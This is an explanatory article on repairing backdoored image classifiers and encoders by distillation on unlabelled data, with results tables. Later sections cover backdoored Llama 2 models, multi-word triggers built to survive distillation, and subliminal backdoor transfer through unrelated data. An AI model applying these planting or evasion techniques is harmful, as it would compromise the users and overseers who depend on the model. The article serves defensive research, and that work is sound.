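# Removing backdoors with unlabelled data, and what happens when that data is not clean

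## Backdoored models and the data used to repair them

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works as its user expects on all other inputs. In an image, the trigger can be a small patch in the corner, a faint overlay across the whole picture or a slight warp. It usually makes the model assign the image to a class the attacker chose, called the target class. Backdoors also work in speech recognisers, text models and malware detectors, but the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that researchers designed most defences for image classifiers.

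Training a large network takes a lot of data and computing power, so many users pay an outside service to do it or download a finished model. In either case, whoever trained the model could have added a backdoor.

### A sticker on a traffic sign

Suppose an attacker trains a traffic-sign classifier for a customer and wants it to label any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. The attacker pastes the sticker onto a tenth of the training photographs, changes their labels to "speed limit", and trains the model as usual on the altered and unaltered photographs together. The sticker is the one feature that all the relabelled images share, so the model learns to answer "speed limit" whenever the sticker is present and to classify signs normally otherwise.

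*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack with a version of this example in which the sticker affected only stop signs. The backdoored model had an average accuracy of 89.3% on ordinary photographs, against 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

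A patch that works on every class can be even more effective. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of the training images to plant such a backdoor in models that classify German traffic signs. The models assigned every test image with the patch to the target class, and still classified 97.22% of ordinary images correctly.

Ordinary testing misses all this because the customer checks the model on held-out photographs, none of which has the sticker, so the test never triggers the second rule. Breaking the accuracy down by class is of limited help. In the *BadNets* experiment, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a customer could detect the drop only by comparing the model with one that had no backdoor, and a customer who had such a model would not need the suspect one.

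### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a repair by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

ASR = (triggered inputs from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class) ÷ (all triggered inputs from non-target classes)

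*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) spells out the restriction to other classes, which matters because a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it is still a speed-limit sign. If one test image in ten showed a speed-limit sign, a model with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of 10% without the restriction.

Neither clean accuracy nor ASR is much use alone. A model that answers "stop" to everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Pang and colleagues trained their backdoored traffic-sign models a little further on clean, correctly labelled images. Clean accuracy rose from 97.22% to 99.80%, but the ASR stayed at 99.99%.

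The ASR has two limits. It counts only answers in the target class, so if the model reads a stickered stop sign as a warning sign instead, the attack counts as a failure, even though a car relying on that answer would still not stop. Computing the ASR also requires the trigger, which researchers have because they planted it themselves. A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they have to choose a repair method based on other people's experiments.

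### The defender's position

The defender in this literature has a trained model and can change its weights, but did not train it and does not have its training data. The attacker may have had full control of the training. In *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), the attacker can add any number of poisoned examples, alter the training procedure or even set the weights by hand. Only the defender's own held-out data is out of the attacker's reach.

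The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class. The defender has some extra data, called auxiliary data in the literature, but Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) specify in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* that it is too small to train a new model. If it were large enough, discarding the suspect model would be simpler than repairing it. Often the defender cannot be sure that there is a backdoor, so a repair that lowers accuracy by five points will sometimes do so on a model that has no backdoor.

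This position rules out many defences that search the training set for suspicious examples. Others try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably flips the model's answers. NIST notes that these methods generally assume a fixed pattern, so triggers that change from image to image are a problem for them. Many repair methods therefore try to disable the backdoor by changing the weights, whatever the trigger was.

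### Repair with labelled images

The standard methods all start from a small set of clean images with correct labels. The simplest is fine-tuning, in which the defender continues training the model on those images. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign model that became active only when the sticker was present. Fine-tuning may barely change such neurons, because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image contributes nothing to the model's answers on those images.

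In Fine-Pruning, the defender runs clean images through the model and removes the neurons that stay dormant, since the backdoor may depend on them. The defender stops pruning when accuracy begins to fall, then fine-tunes the remaining network. Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning because they could build an attack that defeats pruning by making the backdoor use the same neurons as normal classification.

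In Neural Attention Distillation, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) fine-tune a copy of the suspect model. They then train the suspect model both to predict the correct labels and to match the copy's attention maps, which show where in an image the network's intermediate layers respond most strongly.

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for neurons that are sensitive to small weight changes, rather than dormant ones. They scale each neuron's weights and bias up or down slightly, choosing the changes that most reduce accuracy on clean images. Backdoored models lose accuracy under smaller changes than clean models do, and they assign most of the misclassified images to the backdoor's target class even though no trigger is present. The method removes the neurons most responsible for these errors.

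I-BAU, from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, treats repair as a contest between an imagined trigger and the model:

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

Here θ is the model's weights, x_i and y_i are the n clean images and their labels, and L is the classification error. The inner step searches for a single perturbation δ, no larger than C, that causes the most errors when added to every image. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct labels despite δ. A trigger is also a single pattern that works on many images, so a model that withstands the worst δ should also withstand the real trigger, as long as the trigger is no larger than C.

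Such methods usually need 1% to 5% as many images as the original training set. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, this is 500 to 2,500 images. Wu and Wang used 500, and Zeng and colleagues got acceptable results with as few as 100.

How well the methods work depends heavily on the trigger. With 5% of the training data, Li and colleagues cut the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%. Fine-tuning cut it to 37.36% and Fine-Pruning to 67.00%. Pang and colleagues tested each method on their traffic-sign models with 2,500 labelled images. The table shows two of their six attacks, the patch and wavy stripes across the whole image.

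| Method | Patch: ASR (%) | Patch: clean accuracy (%) | Stripes: ASR (%) | Stripes: clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100.00 | 97.22 | 97.80 | 98.87 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.99 | 99.80 | 96.59 | 99.84 |
| Fine-Pruning | 97.71 | 99.54 | 99.06 | 99.80 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 9.22 | 99.79 | 96.64 | 99.86 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 19.00 | 89.47 | 78.43 | 98.22 |
| I-BAU | 0.00 | 99.66 | 30.54 | 99.77 |

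The stripes are a hard case, since the experimenters had to make them conspicuously strong before the model would learn the backdoor at all. At the other extreme, plain fine-tuning was enough to cut the ASR from 93.58% to 0.61% for a trigger that slightly warps the image. Still, the table shows that clean labelled data is not always enough to remove a backdoor. It also sets the standard that any method without labels has to meet.

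### Doing without labels

Most users of a downloaded model do not have its training data, so Pang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume access to even the usual 1–5% of it. Unlabelled images are easier to get. A camera on a car can collect thousands of photographs of traffic signs in a day, but having someone sort them into classes is expensive. Repair without labels can also use images that have no correct label, such as a picture of a dog, which belongs to no class of traffic sign but for which the model still outputs a set of probabilities.

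Without labels, the training signal has to come from another source. One option is the suspect model itself. Pang and colleagues use distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, in this case the suspect model. Another option is to compare examples, for instance by requiring that two altered versions of one photograph produce similar results.

Unlabelled data provides no independent check on the suspect model. Suppose a stop sign with the sticker that triggers the backdoor ends up in the repair data. If a person has labelled it "stop", it helps the repair by teaching the model to ignore the sticker. If the label comes from the suspect model, it will be "speed limit", and the repair will teach the model the backdoor again.

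It also matters where the images come from. Wei and colleagues sort auxiliary data by its relation to the model's training:

- Seen data comes from the training set itself, after someone has filtered out the poison. A defender who downloaded a finished model cannot normally get it. It is an option for someone who trained the model on data from untrusted sources and found the problem later.
- Unseen but similar data comes from the same source as the training set without having been part of it. In experiments this is typically a portion that the researchers held back.
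- Synthetic data comes from a generative model that imitates the training images.
- External data comes from somewhere else altogether, such as the web.

Much of the published evidence rests on data from the first two groups, which are the hardest for an outsider to obtain. *SemPurify* (2026) addresses a related problem, cleaning suspect inputs when the defender cannot look inside the model. It describes a benign dataset with the same distribution as the training data as "a restrictive condition rarely met in practical black-box scenarios." Synthetic and external images are far easier to get, but they resemble the training data less, and the defender has little idea who made the images that come from the web.

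### Three assumptions in "clean unlabelled data"

Papers on repair without labels often say that the defender has clean unlabelled data. This phrase combines three assumptions, any of which can fail while the other two hold: that no example carries the trigger, that the suspect model's outputs on the examples are harmless, and that the examples cover the task.

Whether the trigger is present depends only on the images. A defender can reasonably assume that it is absent from photographs they took themselves, but can only guess that it is absent from images from the web, some of which the attacker may have put there. In the *META-SIFT* experiments, Zeng and colleagues found that several defences that rely on a clean set of labelled examples collapse when even a few poisoned ones get into it.

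Whether an image has been tampered with does not determine whether the model's output on it is harmless. A speed-limit sign with a yellow sticker carries the trigger, but "speed limit" is still the right answer, so a student model that copies that answer learns nothing false from it. An untampered photograph, meanwhile, might happen to contain a yellow patch that the model treats as the sticker. Pang and colleagues' method assumes that clean images do not set off the backdoor. This is plausible for an artificial patch that rarely occurs by chance, but it does not always hold. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built backdoors around patterns that are common in ordinary images, and these pass to a student model through the teacher's outputs on unmodified pictures. Repair with human labels does not need this assumption, because it does not train on the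 suspect model's answers.

Coverage affects what the repaired model can still do. A thousand photographs of dogs may contain no stickers and cause no harmful outputs from a traffic-sign model, but they contain little information about the difference between a stop sign and a warning sign. The images need not match the training data exactly, and Wei and colleagues found that unfamiliar images sometimes help remove a backdoor that familiar ones leave in place. But they also found that clean accuracy falls when the auxiliary images differ from the training data, even if the main difference is brightness. A defender with no labels could not measure that loss, because computing clean accuracy requires labelled test images.

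## Distilling a suspect classifier on unlabelled images

Pang and colleagues found that a new model trained on a suspect classifier's answers mostly doesn't pick up the backdoor, provided that the images are clean and the new model starts as a damaged copy of the classifier.

The suspect model is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed. The student has the same architecture and starts with the teacher's weights, except that random values replace some of them. After distillation, the defender keeps the student and discards the teacher.

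### The loss on one image

A classifier's last layer produces one score for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For distillation, Pang and colleagues first divide the scores by a number T, the temperature:

p[k] = exp(z_k / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the score for class k. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the classes that the teacher ranks second and third have more influence on training. The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

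L = Σ_k p_teacher[k] × ln(p_teacher[k] / p_student[k])

The defender averages this loss over the unlabelled images. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise, and it requires no labels.

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has three classes and the image is an ordinary stop sign. The scores below are invented, and T is 2. (The paper does not give the temperature used in the experiments.)

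| | Stop | Speed limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Student's score | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's probability | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| Contribution to the loss | 0.302 | −0.134 | −0.049 |

The contributions add up to a loss of about 0.12. The slope of this loss with respect to the student's score for class k is (p_student[k] − p_teacher[k]) / T, which is −0.12 for "stop", +0.09 for "speed limit" and +0.03 for "warning". Training moves each score against its slope, so it raises the "stop" score and lowers the other two. With enough steps, the student reproduces the teacher's answer and also its probabilities for the two wrong classes.

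The slope formula also explains why the student has to start out damaged. If it were an exact copy of the teacher, their probabilities would match on every image and all the slopes would be zero. Training would then leave the student unchanged, and the backdoor would remain.

### Resetting part of the student

The defender damages the copy one layer at a time. Each layer has a reset ratio, and for each of its weights the defender draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the ratio, the weight gets a new random value, like those in an untrained network. Otherwise it keeps the teacher's value.

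Pang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a common image network that consists of a first convolutional layer, eight blocks of further layers and a final layer that produces the class scores. The reset ratios rise with depth:

- 0.01 in the first layer and in blocks 1 and 2
- 0.03 in blocks 3 and 4
- 0.09 in blocks 5 and 6
- 0.27 in blocks 7 and 8
- 0.1 in the final layer

The later blocks have far more weights than the early ones, so this resets about a fifth of the network overall.

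In each training step, the defender takes a batch of 256 images, crops and flips them at random, runs them through both models, computes the loss and updates the student's weights. Training in the experiments ran for 100 passes over the images.

The reset ratios are a compromise, because a completely reset student would have to learn the whole task from a few thousand images, which is too few. Early layers pick out simple features that every class depends on, and Pang and colleagues argue that a student has trouble recovering these from the teacher's outputs alone. They therefore concentrate the resetting in the later layers.

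### Why the backdoor can disappear

The loss depends only on the student's outputs for the images in the set. If none of those images has the yellow sticker, the student's output for a stickered stop sign has no effect on the loss. A student can therefore reach a loss of zero with or without a working backdoor, so the loss alone cannot explain why the backdoor goes away.

The rest of the explanation is the reset, which breaks some of the connections between the sticker and the answer "speed limit", along with many useful ones. Training then repairs whatever the student needs for clean images, but nothing in the training data requires it to rebuild the connection to the sticker. A student that ignores the sticker should classify a stickered stop sign as a stop sign, because the rest of the sign is unchanged.

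Pang and colleagues illustrate this by plotting the features the network computes just before its final layer. In a teacher with a noise-overlay backdoor, clean images form ten clusters, one for each class, and triggered images form a separate cluster. Right after the reset, clean images of the same class still lie close together. By the eleventh pass, the triggered images have spread out among the clean ones.

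Lee and colleagues made a more direct measurement in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. They identified the four internal channels that contributed most to each backdoor, then measured how much those channels contributed on 20,000 clean images. Among all channels, they ranked around the 21st percentile or lower for four ordinary triggers and below the first percentile for a warping trigger. Because these channels contribute little on clean images, the teacher's outputs on those images contain little of the backdoor for a student to copy.

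The argument fails if a triggered image gets into the unlabelled set. Suppose the teacher gives a stickered stop sign the scores 0, 6 and 0, while the student's scores are the same as in the table. The loss on that image is 0.54, more than four times the loss on the clean image, and each update on it moves the student towards "speed limit". Neither the paper nor its supplement includes an experiment with triggered images in the unlabelled set, so the results that follow cover only the case where the trigger never appears there.

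### Results with images from the same source

The main experiments cover six attacks on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). For each attack on each dataset, Pang and colleagues trained 14 backdoored models with different target classes and random seeds, 168 in total.

Four of the attacks add a trigger to 10% of the training images and change their labels. The other two are clean-label attacks, which add the trigger only to images already in the target class, so every label still matches what a person sees. These two attacks alter 80% of that class.

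The researchers set aside 5,000 repair images from each collection's test set, used 2,500 of them without labels in the main experiment, and measured accuracy on the remaining test images. These images are well suited to distillation because the teacher classifies nearly all of them correctly. The table gives the averages over the 14 models before and after repair.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: ASR (%) | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy (%) | Traffic signs: ASR (%) | Traffic signs: clean accuracy (%) |
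|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.93 → 3.00 | 92.76 → 92.15 | 100.00 → 0.02 | 97.22 → 96.75 |
| Noise overlay | 100.00 → 4.90 | 94.48 → 93.16 | 100.00 → 0.50 | 98.89 → 97.32 |
| Pattern that varies by image | 91.35 → 1.96 | 87.46 → 86.42 | 98.74 → 0.15 | 98.01 → 96.91 |
| Corner patches (clean-label) | 99.55 → 1.81 | 94.51 → 93.17 | 94.74 → 0.86 | 95.75 → 96.64 |
| Stripes (clean-label) | 95.09 → 0.91 | 93.71 → 92.58 | 97.80 → 1.59 | 98.87 → 97.09 |
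| Slight warp | 97.15 → 9.86 | 93.53 → 92.05 | 93.58 → 0.11 | 98.69 → 97.59 |
| Mean | 97.18 → 3.74 | 92.74 → 91.59 | 97.48 → 0.54 | 97.91 → 97.05 |

On average, repair cost 1.15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on the traffic signs.

Even a model with no backdoor would have an ASR above zero. If a CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong on 8.4% of images and its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.9% of the images from other classes to any given target class. The average of 3.74% therefore probably reflects some remaining backdoor, although part of the difference may arise because a trigger such as a noise overlay makes an image harder to classify.

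### Comparison with labelled repair

Pang and colleagues gave six other methods the same number of images, with correct labels. Five are the standard methods described earlier. The sixth, Mode Connectivity Repair, fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model, finds a path of usable weights between the copy and the original, and picks a model along that path. The table shows averages over the six attacks.

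| Method | Labels | CIFAR-10: ASR (%) | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy (%) | Traffic signs: ASR (%) | Traffic signs: clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 21.31 | 91.98 | 54.87 | 99.81 |
| Fine-Pruning | Yes | 22.55 | 92.25 | 51.82 | 99.72 |
| Mode Connectivity Repair | Yes | 3.04 | 87.69 | 27.19 | 99.68 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Yes | 1.56 | 90.14 | 16.29 | 95.84 |
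| Neural Attention Distillation | Yes | 11.26 | 91.82 | 31.83 | 99.83 |
| I-BAU | Yes | 10.47 | 91.19 | 5.27 | 99.75 |
| Distillation, 2,500 images | No | 3.74 | 91.59 | 0.54 | 97.05 |
| Distillation, 5,000 images | No | 4.87 | 92.11 | 1.26 | 98.16 |

On CIFAR-10, two labelled methods reached a lower ASR than distillation, but both lost more accuracy. On the traffic signs, distillation had the lowest ASR. Much of its advantage there comes from the stripes, which all the labelled methods handled badly.

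Labels still helped on the traffic signs. Five of the six labelled methods raised accuracy to nearly 100%, while distillation lowered it slightly. After repair, the distilled models were wrong on about 3% of clean signs and the I-BAU models on 0.25%. Correct labels can fix the teacher's mistakes, but a student trained to imitate the teacher learns them too. Pang and colleagues call their loss of accuracy negligible, which is fair compared with the suspect model, but the gap from what a few thousand labels would have achieved is large for a traffic-sign reader.

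Whether distillation works better than plain fine-tuning also depends on the attack. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the slight warp on CIFAR-10 to 0.98%, compared with 9.86% after distillation. For the corner patches, the ASR was 97.14% after fine-tuning and 1.81% after distillation.

In a smaller experiment with ten ImageNet classes and four attacks, distillation reduced the average ASR from 97.6% to 2.4% and raised accuracy slightly, from 78.1% to 78.9%. Fine-tuning with labels did about as well, with an ASR of 1.7% and an accuracy of 77.1%.

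### Signs that clean images transmit part of a backdoor

Two of the results fit poorly with the idea that clean images leave the backdoor behind completely. One concerns the amount of poison in the suspect model's training set. Pang and colleagues repeated the patch attack on CIFAR-10 with different shares of poisoned training images:

| Poisoned share of the training set | ASR after distillation (%) | ASR after fine-tuning with labels (%) |
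|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 | 83.5 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 48.4 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% | 19.3 | 6.8 |

Distillation was the best of all seven methods at 1% poisoning and the second worst at 20%. Pang and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning biases the teacher towards the target class in general, and that the student inherits this bias. If they are right, the teacher's outputs can do some harm even on clean images. In a variant of the attack that assigns different wrong answers to different classes instead of using a single target class, the ASR after distillation rose more slowly, from 4.5% at 1% poisoning to 9.9% at 20%.

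Doubling the number of unlabelled images improved accuracy on both collections but also raised the average ASR. Nearly all of the increase came from one trigger in each collection. On CIFAR-10 the ASR for the warp rose from 9.86% to 16.67%, and on the traffic signs the ASR for the stripes rose from 1.59% to 6.31%. Both triggers change the whole image instead of adding a separate object, so a clean photograph might partly resemble a triggered one. If so, imitating the teacher more closely would bring back some of the backdoor. With images from outside the original collection, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was even higher, at roughly 10% to 18%.

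### Reset pattern and soft outputs

On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues compared three ways of resetting about a fifth of the weights. The fraction reset in each layer rose with depth, fell with depth, or stayed the same.

| Reset ratio | Mean ASR (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with depth | 3.74 | 91.59 |
| Same in every layer | 3.87 | 91.39 |
| Falls with depth | 2.11 | 86.30 |

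Resetting many early weights lowers accuracy by about five points. The choice between a rising and a uniform ratio hardly matters, and the uniform reset had the lower ASR for four of the six attacks. This is surprising because the feature plots show clean images of different classes all mixed together just after a uniform reset, which is one of the reasons the paper gives for the rising ratios. Evidently 100 passes of training are enough to separate the classes again.

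The small difference helps a defender who has neither the trigger nor any labels and so cannot tune the ratios. The paper describes its ratios as tuned, and the best values may depend on the network and the dataset.

A second comparison replaced the teacher's soft outputs (its probabilities) with hard outputs, which contain only its top answer. On CIFAR-10 images, hard outputs gave a lower average ASR, 2.77% against 3.74%, but also a lower accuracy, 90.50% against 91.59%. The whole improvement in ASR came from the warp attack, whose ASR fell from 9.86% to 3.16%. Averaged over the other five attacks, ASR was very slightly lower with soft outputs. Perhaps the probabilities the teacher gives to its other answers on clean images contain faint traces of the warp backdoor, which hard outputs remove, but the paper does not test this.

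The results with hard outputs also suggest that the reset accounts for much of the backdoor's removal. The teacher classifies more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so training on its top answers is close to ordinary fine-tuning with a few wrong labels. Yet fine-tuning with correct labels left the corner-patch backdoor at 97.14%, while the reset student with hard outputs ended at 1.86%. The runs may have differed in other ways, and Pang and colleagues do not report fine-tuning a reset model on real labels, which would have shown how much of the difference comes from the reset.

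### The idea before 2022, and tests on other models

The idea of removing a backdoor by distilling on clean unlabelled data predates Pang and colleagues, who write that they are the first to defend against backdoors with unlabelled data. Yoshida and Fujino proposed in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation* (2020) that the user of a backdoored model distil it this way, and gave the same reason, that clean data does not activate the backdoor. They reported that the distilled model performed as well as one that never had a backdoor. In 2022 Saha and colleagues also used unlabelled distillation to repair encoders, which turn an input into a vector of features for other models to use. Pang and colleagues added the partly reset student.

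In *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020), Yoshida and Fujino also use the distilled model to find poisoned examples in the original training set. They run the set through both models and compare the answers. A stickered stop sign should get "speed limit" from the backdoored model and "stop" from the distilled one, so a disagreement suggests that the example is poisoned. This method requires the original training set, so it doesn't help with a downloaded model.

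More recent experiments support the basic claim on a larger scale. Lee and colleagues distilled backdoored ImageNet classifiers into smaller networks using clean images. Four ordinary backdoors had an ASR of 97.7% to 99.98% in the teachers and at most 0.8% in the students. Three of the four students were at about 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Each student was a different network from its teacher, so it could not simply have copied the teacher's weights. However, the training also used correct labels for part of the loss, and far more images than most defenders have.

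In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) got similar results with language models. They distilled each of six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2, which gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a trigger, into a clean Llama 2 using a public set of instructions. The ASR ranged from 10.3% to 93.3% in the teachers and was below 6% in all the students. The trigger words were rare or absent in the instructions, appearing in about 1% of them.

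They warn against relying on this result. An attacker who can guess which instructions people will use for distillation can build a trigger from several words that are common separately but rarely occur together. Even without the full trigger, each word shifts the teacher's probabilities a little towards the harmful answer, and the student learns from these shifts. With such triggers, the attack success rate in students reached about 60%. Distillation is therefore safe only if the parts of the trigger, as well as the full trigger, are absent from the data.

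### Transfer through unrelated data

A student can acquire a backdoor from data that contains no part of the trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. This teacher then generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's probabilities for those sequences. The student's training data contained no names or French, but afterwards it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teacher. It did not answer in French on any of the other prompts.

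The effect varied a lot across three students, with rates between 15.0% and 38.8%. The researchers had kept only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher. When they trained a student on the numbers alone, without the teacher's probabilities, they needed 50 times as much data to get even a weaker effect.

Researchers call this subliminal learning. According to the theory summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, training it on the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The same paper reports that the effect can also occur between models with different starting weights and architectures, so giving the student fresh weights does not guarantee that it will be avoided. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient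 Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found the effect in a small image classifier of handwritten digits. They trained the student to match its teacher only on extra outputs that stood for no digit, and it still picked up an unintended trait.

Pang and colleagues' student keeps about four fifths of the teacher's weights and trains on the teacher's probabilities, both of which might favour such transfer. The low attack success rates in their experiments show that the transfer cannot have been strong for most of the triggers they tried. The experiments cannot show whether it accounts for any of the few percent of attacks that still succeeded.

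A low ASR also does not prove that the backdoor is gone from the weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem, removing unwanted abilities from language models. They took a small model trained on English and Korean and trained it to match the outputs of an English-only model. It came to match them almost perfectly, but when fine-tuned on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than a student that had started from random weights.

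Their remedy closely resembles the partial reset. Before distillation they shrink every weight and add noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise

The number α sets how far the student is from the original, and β sets the strength of the noise. A larger α makes the old ability harder to recover but requires more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and it took 60–80% as much compute. Pang and colleagues did not test whether a few triggered examples would revive a backdoor in their students, which matters to anyone who plans to keep training a repaired model on untrusted data.

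### Successors that use more than clean images

Several later methods also use distillation but give the defender additional resources. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes a repair for models that group images without labels. It also uses a small clean unlabelled set, but the teacher is a separate model trained without poison, and the student is the poisoned model itself. This avoids copying a backdoor from the teacher. However, a defender who already has a clean model for the task has little need to repair the suspect one.

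*BeDKD* (2025) uses a small amount of clean data and some poisoned examples. To find the poisoned examples, the defender first trains a copy of the suspect model on clean data with deliberately wrong labels, which destroys the copy's normal behaviour. The defender then compares the outputs of the copy and the original to pick out the poisoned examples in the training set. The defender therefore also needs the poisoned training set.

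*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closest to Pang and colleagues' setting. Masked diffusion language models fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The defender first reconstructs the trigger, then distils the suspect model into a copy of itself using a small set of clean prompts without answers. The teacher receives each prompt without the trigger, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output whether or not the trigger is added to its own prompt.

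In the traffic-sign example, this would mean showing the teacher a plain stop sign and training the student to give the same answer when the sign has a sticker. An exact copy of the teacher would no longer have zero loss, because its answer to the stickered sign would be wrong. The student therefore needs no reset, and the training removes the backdoor directly. However, the defender has to find the trigger first, which Pang and colleagues' method does not require.

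## Repairing encoders without class labels

The loss that Pang and colleagues use compares the class probabilities of two classifiers, but an encoder outputs only a vector of features, usually several hundred numbers. A company might download an encoder trained on a million unlabelled photographs, run a few thousand labelled traffic signs through it and train a small classifier on the resulting vectors.

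The useful information in feature vectors is how close they are to each other. The numbers in a vector do not stand for competing answers, so it would make little sense to turn them into probabilities. A good encoder gives two stop signs similar vectors and a warning sign a different one. If the encoder has a backdoor, it gives a stop sign with the yellow sticker a vector like those of speed-limit signs. The company's classifier then labels the sign "speed limit", even though all of the company's own training images were clean.

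Researchers measure an encoder's attack success rate (ASR) by training a classifier on its features and recording how often the trigger attack succeeds on that classifier, so the result depends on the classifier's task as well as on the encoder.

### Copying similarities to anchor images

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, use a random set of unlabelled images, called anchors, in place of the missing classes. For a repair image x, the two models' probabilities for anchor j are:

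p_teacher[j] = exp(sim(t(x), t(a_j)) / T) ÷ Σ_k exp(sim(t(x), t(a_k)) / T)

p_student[j] = exp(sim(s(x), t(a_j)) / T) ÷ Σ_k exp(sim(s(x), t(a_k)) / T)

Here t and s are the features that the teacher and the student compute, a_j is the j-th anchor, sim measures how similar two vectors are, and T is a temperature. Both formulas use the teacher's features for the anchors. The loss is again the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

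Suppose three anchors happen to show a stop sign, a speed-limit sign and a warning sign, though the defender does not need to know this. The teacher gives a new photograph of a stop sign similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to these anchors. With T = 0.4, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the same as the teacher's in the earlier classifier example.

As with classifiers, the student should lose the backdoor because it never sees the trigger. Saha and colleagues tested the repair on encoders trained on about 130,000 unlabelled photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They had pasted a small coloured square onto every training image of one class, the target class, which made up 1% of the collection. They then trained a simple classifier on each repaired encoder's features and counted false positives, which are test images from other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class.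 The table gives averages over several encoders.

| Clean unlabelled images for repair | Clean accuracy (%) | False positives without the trigger | False positives with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50.1 | 26.2 | 1,683.2 |
| About 32,000 | 44.6 | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| About 13,000 | 38.3 | 40.5 | 44.8 |
| About 6,500 | 32.1 | 41.0 | 53.7 |

The largest repair set cut the attack success rate from 34% to 0.8% on the test set's 4,950 images from other classes. Most of the remaining errors are ordinary misclassifications, since adding the trigger produced only about three more false positives than leaving it out.

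Accuracy falls much more than in Pang and colleagues' experiments, where 2,500 images were enough to repair a CIFAR-10 classifier with a loss of about one point. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is sensitive to the amount of clean data. With 6,500 images, the repair lowered the backdoored encoder's accuracy on triggered images from 31.8% to 29.4%.

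### Which teacher, student and loss work best

In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) varied each part of the method in turn. They trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and used the encoders' features to classify traffic signs, house numbers and object photographs from STL10. The defender had 2,500 clean images from the encoder's original training set.

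They used two attacks. Saha and colleagues' attack poisons the training data. In BadEncoder, the attacker controls the training and directly pulls the features of triggered images towards those of the target class.

Defenders can try to clean the suspect encoder before using it as the teacher. Han and colleagues tested this separately with fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and a method that reconstructs the trigger. Plain fine-tuning gave the best balance of low ASR and high accuracy. They suggest that the other three methods suit encoders less well because they were developed for supervised models.

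They then compared three students: the poisoned encoder, a network with random weights, and a "warmed-up" network that started from random weights and was trained briefly on the clean images. The table shows the results with the fine-tuned teacher, averaged over both attacks and all three tasks.

| Encoder | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.6 | 74.4 |
| Fine-tuned teacher, no distillation | 17.8 | 68.9 |
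| Student: poisoned encoder | 18.4 | 70.1 |
| Student: random network | 11.7 | 69.9 |
| Student: warmed-up network | 12.1 | 69.5 |

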